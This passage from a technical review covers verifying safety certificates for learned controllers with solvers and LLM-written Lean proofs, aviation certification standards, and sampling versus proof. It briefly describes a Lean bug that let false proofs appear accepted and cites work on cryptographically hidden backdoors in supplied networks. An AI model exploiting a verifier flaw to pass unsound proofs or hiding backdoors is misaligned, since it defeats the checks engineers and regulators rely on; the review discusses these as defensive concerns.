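The system with the circular barrier is the running example of Cao and colleagues. The solver cvc5 proved that the inputs stay within their limits, and Z3 settled the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets. The condition on Ḃ contains cos x₁. dReal supports cosines but needs finite bounds on every variable, and the domain is the whole plane. That left cvc5, which timed out. (On the unit circle both variables lie between −1 and 1, so an engineer who added these bounds could have used dReal after all. Some of the solvers' failures depend on how the program phrases the query.)

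The model then tried Lean. Its first proof cited the inequality cos x ≥ −1 under an incomplete name. The error message included a suggestion from Lean's mathematics library, cos x ≥ 1 − x²/2. The second proof used this inequality with the wrong syntax, and the third compiled.

The accepted proof follows the hand calculation given earlier. The cosine inequality shows that 1 + cos x₁ is not negative. A Lean procedure called ring confirms the expansion of Ḃ into separate terms, and another, nlinarith, combines the bounds on those terms to prove Ḃ ≤ −0.3.

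In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* disclosed a bug that made Lean appear to accept a false proof. Compiled code for cutting up text gave a different answer from its mathematical definition, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. The bug affects stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, including 4.32.2, which Cao and colleagues used. But exploiting it requires an extra axiom that assumes the compiler is correct, and LLM2Cert rejects any proof that relies on more than Lean's three standard axioms.

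Most of the evidence, however, comes from solvers rather than Lean. The 81 certificates have 296 conditions in total, and 253 of these rest on a solver returning "unsat". For 52 certificates, including all the polynomial ones, the solvers settled every condition.

### The same certificates, two kinds of proof

To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues froze the 81 certificates and gave each method 15 minutes per condition.

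| Method | Polynomial (41) | Mean time | Non-polynomial (40) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT only | 41 | 1.7 s | 18 | 8.3 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 512 s | 34 | 638 s |
| Routed, as in the full system | 41 | 2.5 s | 40 | 239 s |

The times are averages over the certificates that each method verified. Routing verified all 81 certificates because the comparison includes only those that the full system had already verified. A simpler rule, which tries the solvers first and sends the rest to Lean, would have verified 80, so the choice of route added only one.

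Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition increased the number of certificates they verified only from 58 to 59. Lean was much slower but verified 21 certificates that the solvers could not, all non-polynomial. The language model repaired more Lean proofs when it was given better error reports. Of 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed, it repaired one when it was told only that the proof had failed, 17 when it was given the compiler's messages, and 21 when a program had sorted the messages and looked up relevant lemmas.

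### Systems with five or more variables

Cao and colleagues found 29 entries in the literature with at least five variables and kept seven. Eight of the others repeated a single system. Nine more were not really high-dimensional, because feedback cancelled the nonlinear terms or the extra variables were linear, passive or decoupled. The benchmark has 25 systems with five or more variables, including extended and new ones.

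LLM2Cert verified 8 of the 14 new systems (57 per cent) and 73 of the 91 others (80 per cent). This gap does not isolate the effect of dimension, because the new systems are also non-polynomial and coupled. The published scores do not separate out the other 11 systems with five or more variables, so LLM2Cert verified between 8 and 19 of the 25 such systems. Combining methods helps because a method used alone must prove every condition of a certificate. It helped most on the new systems, where SMT alone and Lean alone verified only one each.

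Of the 24 failed attempts, six produced no usable certificate before the deadline and 18 reached Lean. Ten of those 18 ended when a call to the model timed out or the 40 minutes ran out. The other eight ended with invalid output, other timeouts, a rate limit on the model's interface and, in one case, output from the model saying it could not finish. These are the last events in the logs, and Cao and colleagues caution against treating them as mathematical causes of the failures.

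High dimension cannot explain all the failures. Fourteen of them were on systems from the literature, and only seven of those systems have five or more variables, so at least seven failures were on systems with four or fewer.

At least one task is impossible because its system is safe but no function satisfies the strict conditions. Its dynamics are ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁. The starting states are those where neither variable is positive, and the unsafe states are those with x₁ > 0. The origin is a starting state on the edge of the unsafe set, so a continuous barrier must be zero there. The origin is also an equilibrium, so Ḃ is zero there, but the theorem requires it to be negative.

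### Proof length and state dimension

One of the new ten-variable systems shows how a symbolic proof can avoid exponential growth. Its variables form a ring, and each obeys

ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁/4 + xᵢ₊₂/(20(1 + xᵢ₊₂²)).

Let V be the sum of the squares. The first term contributes −2V to V̇. Since 2|xᵢxⱼ| ≤ xᵢ² + xⱼ², the second contributes at most V/2 and the third at most V/10. Therefore V̇ ≤ −1.4V, and every trajectory converges to the origin. The same three-line proof would work for a hundred variables. A finite grid could not prove that every trajectory converges, because it covers only a bounded box.

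The proof is short because each variable's pull towards zero outweighs the coupling. The sum of squares also works for at least two more of the 14 new systems, so some of them are easier than their dimension suggests. The benchmark also includes drone models with six and nine variables, which would be a harder test, but the published scores do not show whether LLM2Cert verified them.

Formulas can also go beyond the polynomials that sum-of-squares programmes search. One extended task asks for a proof that the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ converges from every starting state. The function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² works. With s = x₁²/(1 + x₁²), which lies between 0 and 1,

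V̇ = −2(x₂² − s·x₂ + s),

and the bracket is positive except at the origin. No polynomial can do the same. A trajectory from (1, k) passes through (eᵏ⁻¹/k, 1), so V would have to be larger at (1, k) than at a point exponentially farther away.

The length of a symbolic proof depends on the formulas and on whether anyone finds the right inequalities, and the dimension n matters only through these. But the certificate must have a short formula, which a neural network with thousands of weights rarely has. Verifying arbitrary ReLU networks is also still co-NP-complete, so if every valid network had a short proof, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers doubt. LLM2Cert avoids this problem by proposing certificates that are easy to prove. Its certified sets may be smaller as a result, since it does not try to enlarge them. It also needs explicit equations and does not yet handle random disturbances.

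### From fuzz tests to proofs

Software engineers face a similar choice between sampling and proof. A fuzz test runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods firm, used the model Claude to turn such tests into proofs. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzz testing project. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years despite the fuzz testing.

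EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The guarantee applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a program can satisfy it and still return a wrong answer.

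An input of that size can have more than 500 million bits, so no grid could cover all the possible inputs. Proofs about programs usually rely on invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that every step preserves, much like the condition on a barrier certificate in discrete time. These proofs can still be very long. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), Claude wrote 180 million lines. Code may also be easier to prove safe than a trained network, because programmers usually have a reason for believing that each step is safe, and a proof can make that reason explicit.

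Testing also remains useful for software that comes with proofs. On the blog kirancodes.me, a programmer describes having Claude fuzz a compression library with correctness proofs in Lean. After about 106 million runs, the most substantial find was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses and that the library's proofs did not cover.

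## What safety standards and regulators accept

An aircraft maker that wants to fly a learned controller has to convince an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that the controller is safe. Both authorities limit how often dangerous failures may occur. A scenario guarantee resembles these limits, but the authorities apply them mainly to hardware that wears out or breaks. They judge software by how rigorously its makers developed and checked it.

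### Failure rates

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes ways to comply with the agency's safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes. The applicant sorts possible failures by severity, and each severity class has a maximum average probability per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
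| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

These figures are orders of magnitude, so a calculated value of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still be accepted for a catastrophic failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where 10⁻⁹ comes from. Aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to have fewer than one. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, dividing that limit equally among them gives each one 10⁻⁹ per hour.

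Engineers usually reach such a low figure with designs in which several parts must fail before anyone is in danger. If two independent components each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and warns that a calculation alone is generally insufficient.

This reasoning doesn't apply to design errors. Two computers that run the same neural controller make the same mistake at the same state, so a second copy gives no protection at states where the certificate is wrong. The FAA expects applicants to look for such common causes. It also accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for a complex system. The applicant may then rely on development assurance, a programme of planned reviews, analyses and tests that becomes stricter as the possible consequences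 get worse.

For software, the FAA refers applicants to DO-178, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA. The current version, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how severe the effects of a failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. RTCA attaches no failure rate to any level, and a safety assessment cannot use a level as a failure rate.

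IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, makes a similar distinction for industrial plants and machinery. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use | Probability of failure on demand, for functions needed at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
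| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Under the 2010 edition, engineers calculate these figures for random hardware failures. For software, the standard sets how strongly it recommends each development technique at each level. Formal proof is "recommended" at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and "highly recommended" at SIL 4.

An annex also describes a statistical method for existing software with a long operating record. By the holdout formula, 46,000 demands without a failure bound the probability of failure on demand by 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence, and a test rig can supply that many. Bounding the failure rate of a function that runs continuously by 10⁻⁸ per hour, with the same confidence, takes 460 million hours without a failure, or more than 50,000 years.

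### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out the classic argument against failure rates for critical software. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. If each input triggers an error with probability p, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

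1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ Kpt.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a program that receives ten inputs per second and may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Its probability of failure per input, p, can then be no higher than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that just meets this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a statistically convincing test would take even longer.

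Engineers might instead fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling error rate. For one program in Butler and Finelli's data, they would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Separate teams can also write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version runs once per second and fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the voted system fails in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, that probability could be as high as 10⁻². Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as before. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict.

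Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. Suppose an engineer initially considers every failure rate λ equally plausible, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The updated probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), and the probability that the program survives another t hours is

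t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. For the probability of failure in the next hour to be 10⁻⁹, the program must already have run for about a billion hours without a failure. An engineer who starts with more confidence in the program can claim higher reliability, but that claim rests mainly on the initial confidence.

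In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Such levels can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but he doubts that standards will ever require it, because it will not be practical in every case. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

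### Converting ε into a rate

Engineers can run far more tests on a mathematical model than on a physical system. About 2 × 10¹⁰ evaluations of a certificate condition with no violations give ε = 10⁻⁹ at β = 10⁻⁹. At a million evaluations per second, that takes less than six hours. Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time but saw little hope in it for flight control, partly because someone also has to check whether each output is correct. That check is easy for a certificate because the sign of one number shows whether the condition holds.

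However, this ε is a share of sampled states, while the aviation limit is a probability per hour of flight. To relate them, suppose engineers have proved a discrete-time barrier B's conditions on the starting and unsafe sets. B must then rise at some step for an accident to happen, so an accident is at most as likely as a visit to a violating state.

A controller that acts ten times per second visits 36,000 states in an hour. If each visited state violates the condition with probability at most ε, the probability of at least one violation in that hour is at most 36,000ε, even if successive states are correlated. For ε = 10⁻⁹, this bound is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high even for a major failure. Meeting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires ε = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 7.5 × 10¹⁴ samples with no violations. One machine checking a million samples per second would take 24 years, and a thousand such machines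 would take about nine days.

The calculation assumes that the aircraft visits states in the same proportions as the sampler. In the earlier ten-variable example, some states were 1,024 times as likely in operation as in sampling. With that difference, the nine days on a thousand machines would become 24 years.

The FAA also restricts the choice of operating distribution. When an aeroplane's design has to cover a condition such as flying in cloud, applicants should usually assign that condition a probability of 1. They cannot then discount a violation that occurs only in cloud on the grounds that most flights have clear weather. A scenario guarantee would therefore have to hold for flights in cloud by themselves.

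In continuous time, the conversion also requires a lower limit on how long each visit to a violating region lasts. A system that enters such a region once an hour, for 3.6 microseconds each time, spends only 10⁻⁹ of its time there.

Sampling whole flights avoids comparing sampled states with those visited in flight. About 2 × 10¹⁰ simulated one-hour flights without an accident would bound the accident probability by 10⁻⁹ per flight. At 36,000 steps each, these flights would take as much computation as the 7.5 × 10¹⁴ states above. The starting states, winds and pilot commands would still have to follow the same distribution as in real operation.

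If a failure matters only during one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit per flight, however short the phase. A sound proof can still leave the bound on failure probability far above this limit. Kong and colleagues proved that their tiltrotor completes its transition to forward flight with probability at least 0.95. If a failed transition meant losing the aircraft, the bound on failure probability would have to be 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.05, and the certificate would need λ = 10⁹ instead of 20.

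All these calculations concern the model, and only tests on the real aircraft can show how well the model matches it. If 10,000 hours of flight tests revealed no dangerous difference, engineers could say with 99 per cent confidence that such differences occur at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is 460,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures, so they would have to justify the rest of the safety claim with physics, safety margins and backup systems. A formal proof based on the same equations also depends on how well the model matches the aircraft.

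### Proof in place of some tests

Aviation standards already allow formal proof for conventional software. In 2011 RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. It covers theorem proving, model checking (a search through all the states of a model) and abstract interpretation, which computes bounds on everything a program could do. Applicants can choose to use these methods in place of some reviews and tests at any software level.

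Applicants who choose formal methods must use notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and show that the method is sound. Bound propagation with outward rounding could meet the soundness requirement. Random sampling would fail it however small ε is, as would a pipeline that counts δ-sat as a pass. Sampling results might still support the safety case as test evidence.

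Even with a proof, developers still have to test the compiled code on the actual computer, because the proof concerns a mathematical model of the program. If proof replaces tests that would have measured code coverage, developers must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended functions.

DO-333 covers software, but a safety certificate concerns the whole loop of controller and aircraft. Proving that Ḃ is negative therefore requires more than a proof that the computer evaluates a neural network correctly. It also requires the aircraft's equations of motion, which are among the assumptions the applicant would have to justify.

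### Learned components

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why neural networks do not fit the existing software standards. Developers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for individual weights. They also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but a single test can give 100 per cent coverage of a network because every input uses all the neurons to some degree.

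The table summarises the evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe for each new framework.

| Framework | Statistical bound | Formal proof | Software levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept papers | Required | Under study as an acceptable method | C and D initially |
| FAA, agreed project by project | Expected error and confidence required | No specific requirement | D in the first project |
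| Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard (draft) | None specified | None specified | C and D in the first version |

EASA's approach centres on what it calls learning assurance. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on unseen operational data. In its concept papers, EASA therefore asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit a model's error on new data, much as a scenario guarantee does. It expects applicants to combine tests on independent data with theoretical analysis.

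These bounds supplement the rest of the assurance process and could hardly establish a failure rate alone. For example, a level C component might analyse ten camera images per second and have to keep its failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. If every wrong output counted as a failure, a holdout test at β = 10⁻⁹ would need about 75 billion independent images without an error.

EASA studied these questions with companies. Its first report, published in 2020 with the Swiss firm Daedalean, covered design assurance for neural networks, including generalisation theory, and used a visual landing system as its example. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) adds that performance guarantees must still hold when the network moves from the development computer to the aircraft's hardware, which is the problem behind the rounding attacks described earlier. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on formal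 methods, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part as the example. A later research project, MLEAP, examined methods for assessing generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data.

For now, EASA excludes learned components at levels A and B, so neither a statistical bound nor a proof would qualify one. EASA does not lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system. It also limits initial applications to supervised learning completed before deployment, which rules out controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

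The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, is guidance that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, which may operate with no human present. The third issue was still a proposal that September, according to an account EASA prepared for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). In that account, EASA lists generalisation and robustness among the properties applicants should verify, and asks whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

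EASA is also preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation runs for three months and that a second proposal is due in 2026. The work builds on the second concept paper, according to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA has been clearer about its objectives than about how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

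The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and priorities. The FAA said that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran until 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

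In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence. The model's expected error and a level of confidence in its output are statistical. The other four are precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. A sound bound on a network's output could serve as evidence of low sensitivity, but the FAA does not specifically ask for a proof.

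Its first project was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance at level D. The network only advises the pilots, so the project did not have to show that a learned controller is safe.

SAE, a US engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

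Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about the draft because it focuses on the development process rather than the finished model. Certificates, whether sampled or proved, are evidence about the finished model. The committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

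## Arguments over when sampling suffices and when proof is needed

Aviation authorities have yet to decide what evidence could qualify a learned controller for the most critical functions, and researchers disagree about it. Many control theorists accept a small risk if they can measure it, because exact methods are often too slow or too cautious. Researchers in formal methods object that a safety theorem guarantees nothing if one of its premises is false even in rare cases. Much of the dispute is about how wrong the model might be and who or what chooses the states the system visits.

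### Accepting a small risk

Control theorists turned to sampling partly because some questions were too hard to answer exactly. Vidyasagar and Blondel (2001), in *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems*, list several such questions. One is whether a linear system stays stable for every choice of its coefficients within given intervals. A system with ten state variables has 100 coefficients, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of extreme values alone. For such problems, they write, "one is forced to make some compromises in the notion of" solving them. Their compromise is to test random choices of the coefficients, because the number of tests needed does not depend on the dimension.

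In *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) describe another way around NP-hardness, which is to solve an easier problem whose solutions are also valid for the original. Sum-of-squares programmes do this, but their answers may be overly conservative.

Sampling can also lead to better designs. In *Variable Robustness Control*, Campi and Garatti (2010) argue that designing for the worst case often gives poor performance in all other cases. They say that in many applications "a 100%-guarantee is not necessary", and that settling for 99 per cent may improve performance considerably.

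Garatti and Campi (2013), in *Modulating Robustness in Control Design*, explain this with geometry. Suppose ten uncertain parameters fill a box. Cutting each range to 70 per cent of its length leaves 2.8 per cent of the volume, so the designer gives up nearly all the cases. Often, though, the cases that spoil performance lie in a region that is long but has little volume. Their example is a cube half as wide as the box, like the one described earlier in which violations can go undetected. Ignoring this cube improves the design and excludes little probability, but it leaves the system without a guarantee across half of each parameter's range.

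Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens inside the cube. In the noise-cancelling example described earlier, the exceptions are systems with noisier output, which hurts nobody. Garatti and Campi recommend worst-case design where it still performs adequately, and they observe that the founders of robust control did not consider a probabilistic compromise acceptable for stability. Their argument for sampling is strongest when a violation worsens performance rather than causing an accident.

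### A premise that holds almost everywhere

The formal-methods objection to sampling is logical. A violation at a single state can make the barrier theorem's conclusion false, as Prajna's function x³ shows. Kong and colleagues, who use both methods, describe their sampled guarantee as the weaker of the two.

Vidyasagar and Blondel met the same difficulty in one of their own problems, which asks whether any matrix in a family is singular (has determinant zero). Under uniform sampling, singular matrices have probability zero, so a random test would almost surely pass every family. They therefore replaced the question with a different one that sampling can address, whether the size of the determinant always exceeds a chosen tolerance. For a single number between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.01 widens the one bad point, zero, into an interval with a probability of one per cent, which 459 samples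 would hit with 99 per cent confidence.

The objection is weaker against tests of whole runs. In these tests, ε is an upper bound on the share of runs that end in an accident, so engineers can interpret it without a barrier theorem.

### Grading the evidence

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) place tests and proofs on a single scale from 0 to 10. They cover AI in general, including systems far more capable than an aircraft controller. They want each safety-critical system to come with a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies evidence that the system meets the specification in that model, and the scale grades the verifier.

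| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | No quantitative guarantee, informal tests, or a standard set of tests |
| 3 to 5 | Randomised tests and automated searches for failures |
| 6 and 7 | Searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever |
| 8 | A search of this kind with a formula for how much it has left uncovered |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
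| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. A scenario guarantee comes closest to level 8 because it bounds the uncovered share by ε, though only with confidence 1 − β. A sound proof reaches level 9. Sampling therefore fares better on this scale than under the logical objection. But the scale does not distinguish between a share of states and a share of runs, so two guarantees at the same level can leave very different risks.

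Dalrymple and colleagues are more critical of ordinary testing. They say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This inference is loose, because a car with exactly that rate would pass the test 37 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent confidence takes 4.6 million miles. They add that the conclusion fails if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. They advise developers to assume that the distribution of situations will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create new ones.

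The main objection they consider is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last reply is the weakest, because a verifier has to bound the results of everything the system might do, while a planner only needs to predict the results of one plan that works. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can inspect.

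One proposal for human behaviour is to let the model allow a whole set of actions and require safety for each of them. The drawback is excessive caution, since a car that must be safe whatever a pedestrian does may have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

They also expected AI to take over much of the skilled labour that proofs require. The language-model proofs of 2026 support this expectation for software and for certificates with short formulas, but they do not make it easier to show that a world model is accurate.

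### When the model is wrong

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that worst-case design can be the more dangerous choice, because a proof about the wrong equations can give false confidence. A worst-case proof covers only the cases its designer assumed. In their example of a tank that drains through an outlet, one coefficient in the linear model grows without limit as the tank empties, so no bounded range for that coefficient covers every possible level in the tank.

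Their main example is the system ẏ = py + bu. The parameter p has a normal distribution with mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and b has mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The designer assumes that each parameter lies within 17 of its mean, which defines a box containing 91 per cent of systems. Controller A, which filters the measurement before acting on it, is stable for every system in the box. Controller B, u = −2y, is unstable in about 0.02 per cent of the box's area.

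Controller A, the one with the proof, is unstable whenever p exceeds 10. This happens with probability 2.3 per cent, always outside the box. Controller B is unstable only when p exceeds 2b, which has a probability of about 0.02 per cent. Controller A is therefore 112 times as likely to be unstable, even though it looks safer. With other numbers, Chen and colleagues find a ratio of about 22,000.

However, B also has a worst-case proof, for a slightly smaller box. B is stable for every system within 16.6 of the means, while A's limit is just under 17.5. It was a mistake to rank the controllers by the size of the box. Random samples from the box would have led to the same mistake, because A is stable for all of them. Samples from the true distribution would have revealed it, since 1,000 of them would include about 23 systems that A makes unstable.

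Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of model error. If a proof covers N steps and the model is wrong with probability at most μ at each step, the property holds in reality with probability at least (1 − μ)ᴺ. For μ = 10⁻⁶ and a controller that acts ten times a second, this is 96.5 per cent over an hour, leaving a risk of up to 3.5 per cent. If a sampled certificate added a risk of 10⁻⁹ per step, the hourly risk would rise by less than 0.004 percentage points. Replacing the sampled certificate with a proof would remove about a thousandth of the total risk, so engineers in this position would do better to spend their time improving the model.

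This is the best argument for sampling, but most scenario guarantees depend on the same equations as the proof. Samples recorded from the real machine avoid this problem, but there are too few of them to establish a very low failure rate, as the earlier flight-test example showed.

The other is that a proof can cover many models at once. In the two-variable example, the margin of 0.3 that allows for rounding errors in the control inputs also allows for any disturbance to the dynamics of length less than 0.15. This limit is the margin divided by 2, the length of B's gradient on the unit circle. The same short proof therefore covers every system whose rates of change differ from the model's by less than 0.15 on the circle, whether because of friction, wind or a deliberate push.

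The limit of 0.15 is still a claim about the physical machine, so no proof can establish it. Engineers can test it by comparing predicted and measured rates of change. If about 4,600 independent measurements all fall within the limit, engineers can be 99 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of such measurements would exceed it. The remaining uncertainty is statistical, but it concerns one physical quantity that engineers can monitor during operation.

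### When something selects the bad states

A violation probability applies to states drawn at random, but an attacker can choose states deliberately. In the 2 × 10¹⁰ random tests needed for ε = 10⁻⁹, a violating region with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ would go undetected about four times in five. An attacker with a copy of the controller and the same computing speed, a million states per second, would find this region by random guessing in about 28 hours on average. A gradient-based search might be much faster. The attacker would still have to steer the machine into the region, which may not be possible.

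The complexity results discussed earlier apply to attackers too, so some violations may be very hard to find. But someone who supplied the network may already know where the violations are. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

An optimiser can have a similar effect even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes and picks the shortest one that passes a certificate check. Each route independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe in a way the check misses, and every unsafe route is shorter than every safe one. The planner will choose an unsafe route whenever there is one, so its chance of choosing one is about 63 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a route picked at random.

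Ordinary feedback also selects states, as in the earlier examples where every trajectory converged on a small violating region.

These arguments are weak when the cases met in service come from the sampled distribution. For example, a robot arm's controller does not choose which parcel comes next. If the test parcels came from the same stream as those in service, ε bounds the share of parcels that the arm will mishandle. Sampling whole runs also accounts for feedback, but not for an attacker or for a planner that chooses among starting states.

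### The questions that decide a case

The first question should be how much computing time a sound check needs. If a solver can prove the conditions overnight, there is little reason to accept a weaker guarantee, and the other questions matter only for judging the model.

If a proof is impractical, the next question is who or what selects the states. A smaller ε does not help if an attacker or an optimiser selects them. If they arise by chance, engineers also need to know their distribution. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, note that the estimated probability depends on this distribution and ask which one is "reasonable" when the true one is unknown. They examine the uniform distribution under two worst-case criteria. Even with a defensible default distribution, ε does not predict how often failures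 will occur in operation.

The harm a failure would cause determines how small ε must be. If a sorting robot handles a million parcels a year and drops at most one in 100,000, the company can expect no more than ten drops a year and can compare their cost with that of a proof. The same rate would be intolerable if each failure killed someone.

An independent fallback can turn a serious failure into a minor one. But it has to work in the states where the main controller fails, and these are often difficult for any controller. A fallback with its own proof avoids this problem because it works in every state the proof covers.

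The table applies these questions to three cases.

| Question | Three-variable aircraft transition | Ten variables with a proven backup | System facing an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers afford a sound check? | Yes | For the backup, but not for the main controller | If they restrict what the attacker can change |
| What selects the states? | The controller, the pilot and the wind | Mostly the main controller | The attacker |
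| Is the distribution known? | Roughly | From operating records | No |
| What does one failure cost? | Possibly the aircraft | A switch to the backup | As much as the attacker can manage |
| Is there an independent fallback? | Perhaps not in mid-transition | Yes | Only if it is out of the attacker's reach |
| Suitable evidence | Proof, plus simulated flights | Proof for the backup, samples for the rest | Proof, or less exposure to attack |

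Kong and colleagues needed less than a day to prove that their tiltrotor aircraft completes its transition with probability at least 0.95. Using a sampled certificate instead would save at most that day, which isn't worth giving up a sound guarantee because a failure could destroy the aircraft.

Simulated flights are still useful because they estimate average risk, whereas the bound of 0.95 holds from every starting state. If engineers simulated 46,000 transitions without a failure, they could say with 99 per cent confidence that at most one in 10,000 fails, a much smaller figure than 0.95. But it would be an average over the sampled starting states, and a few of those could be far more dangerous than the rest. Both results also assume random disturbances of a given strength, so neither covers a long, steady gust outside that model.

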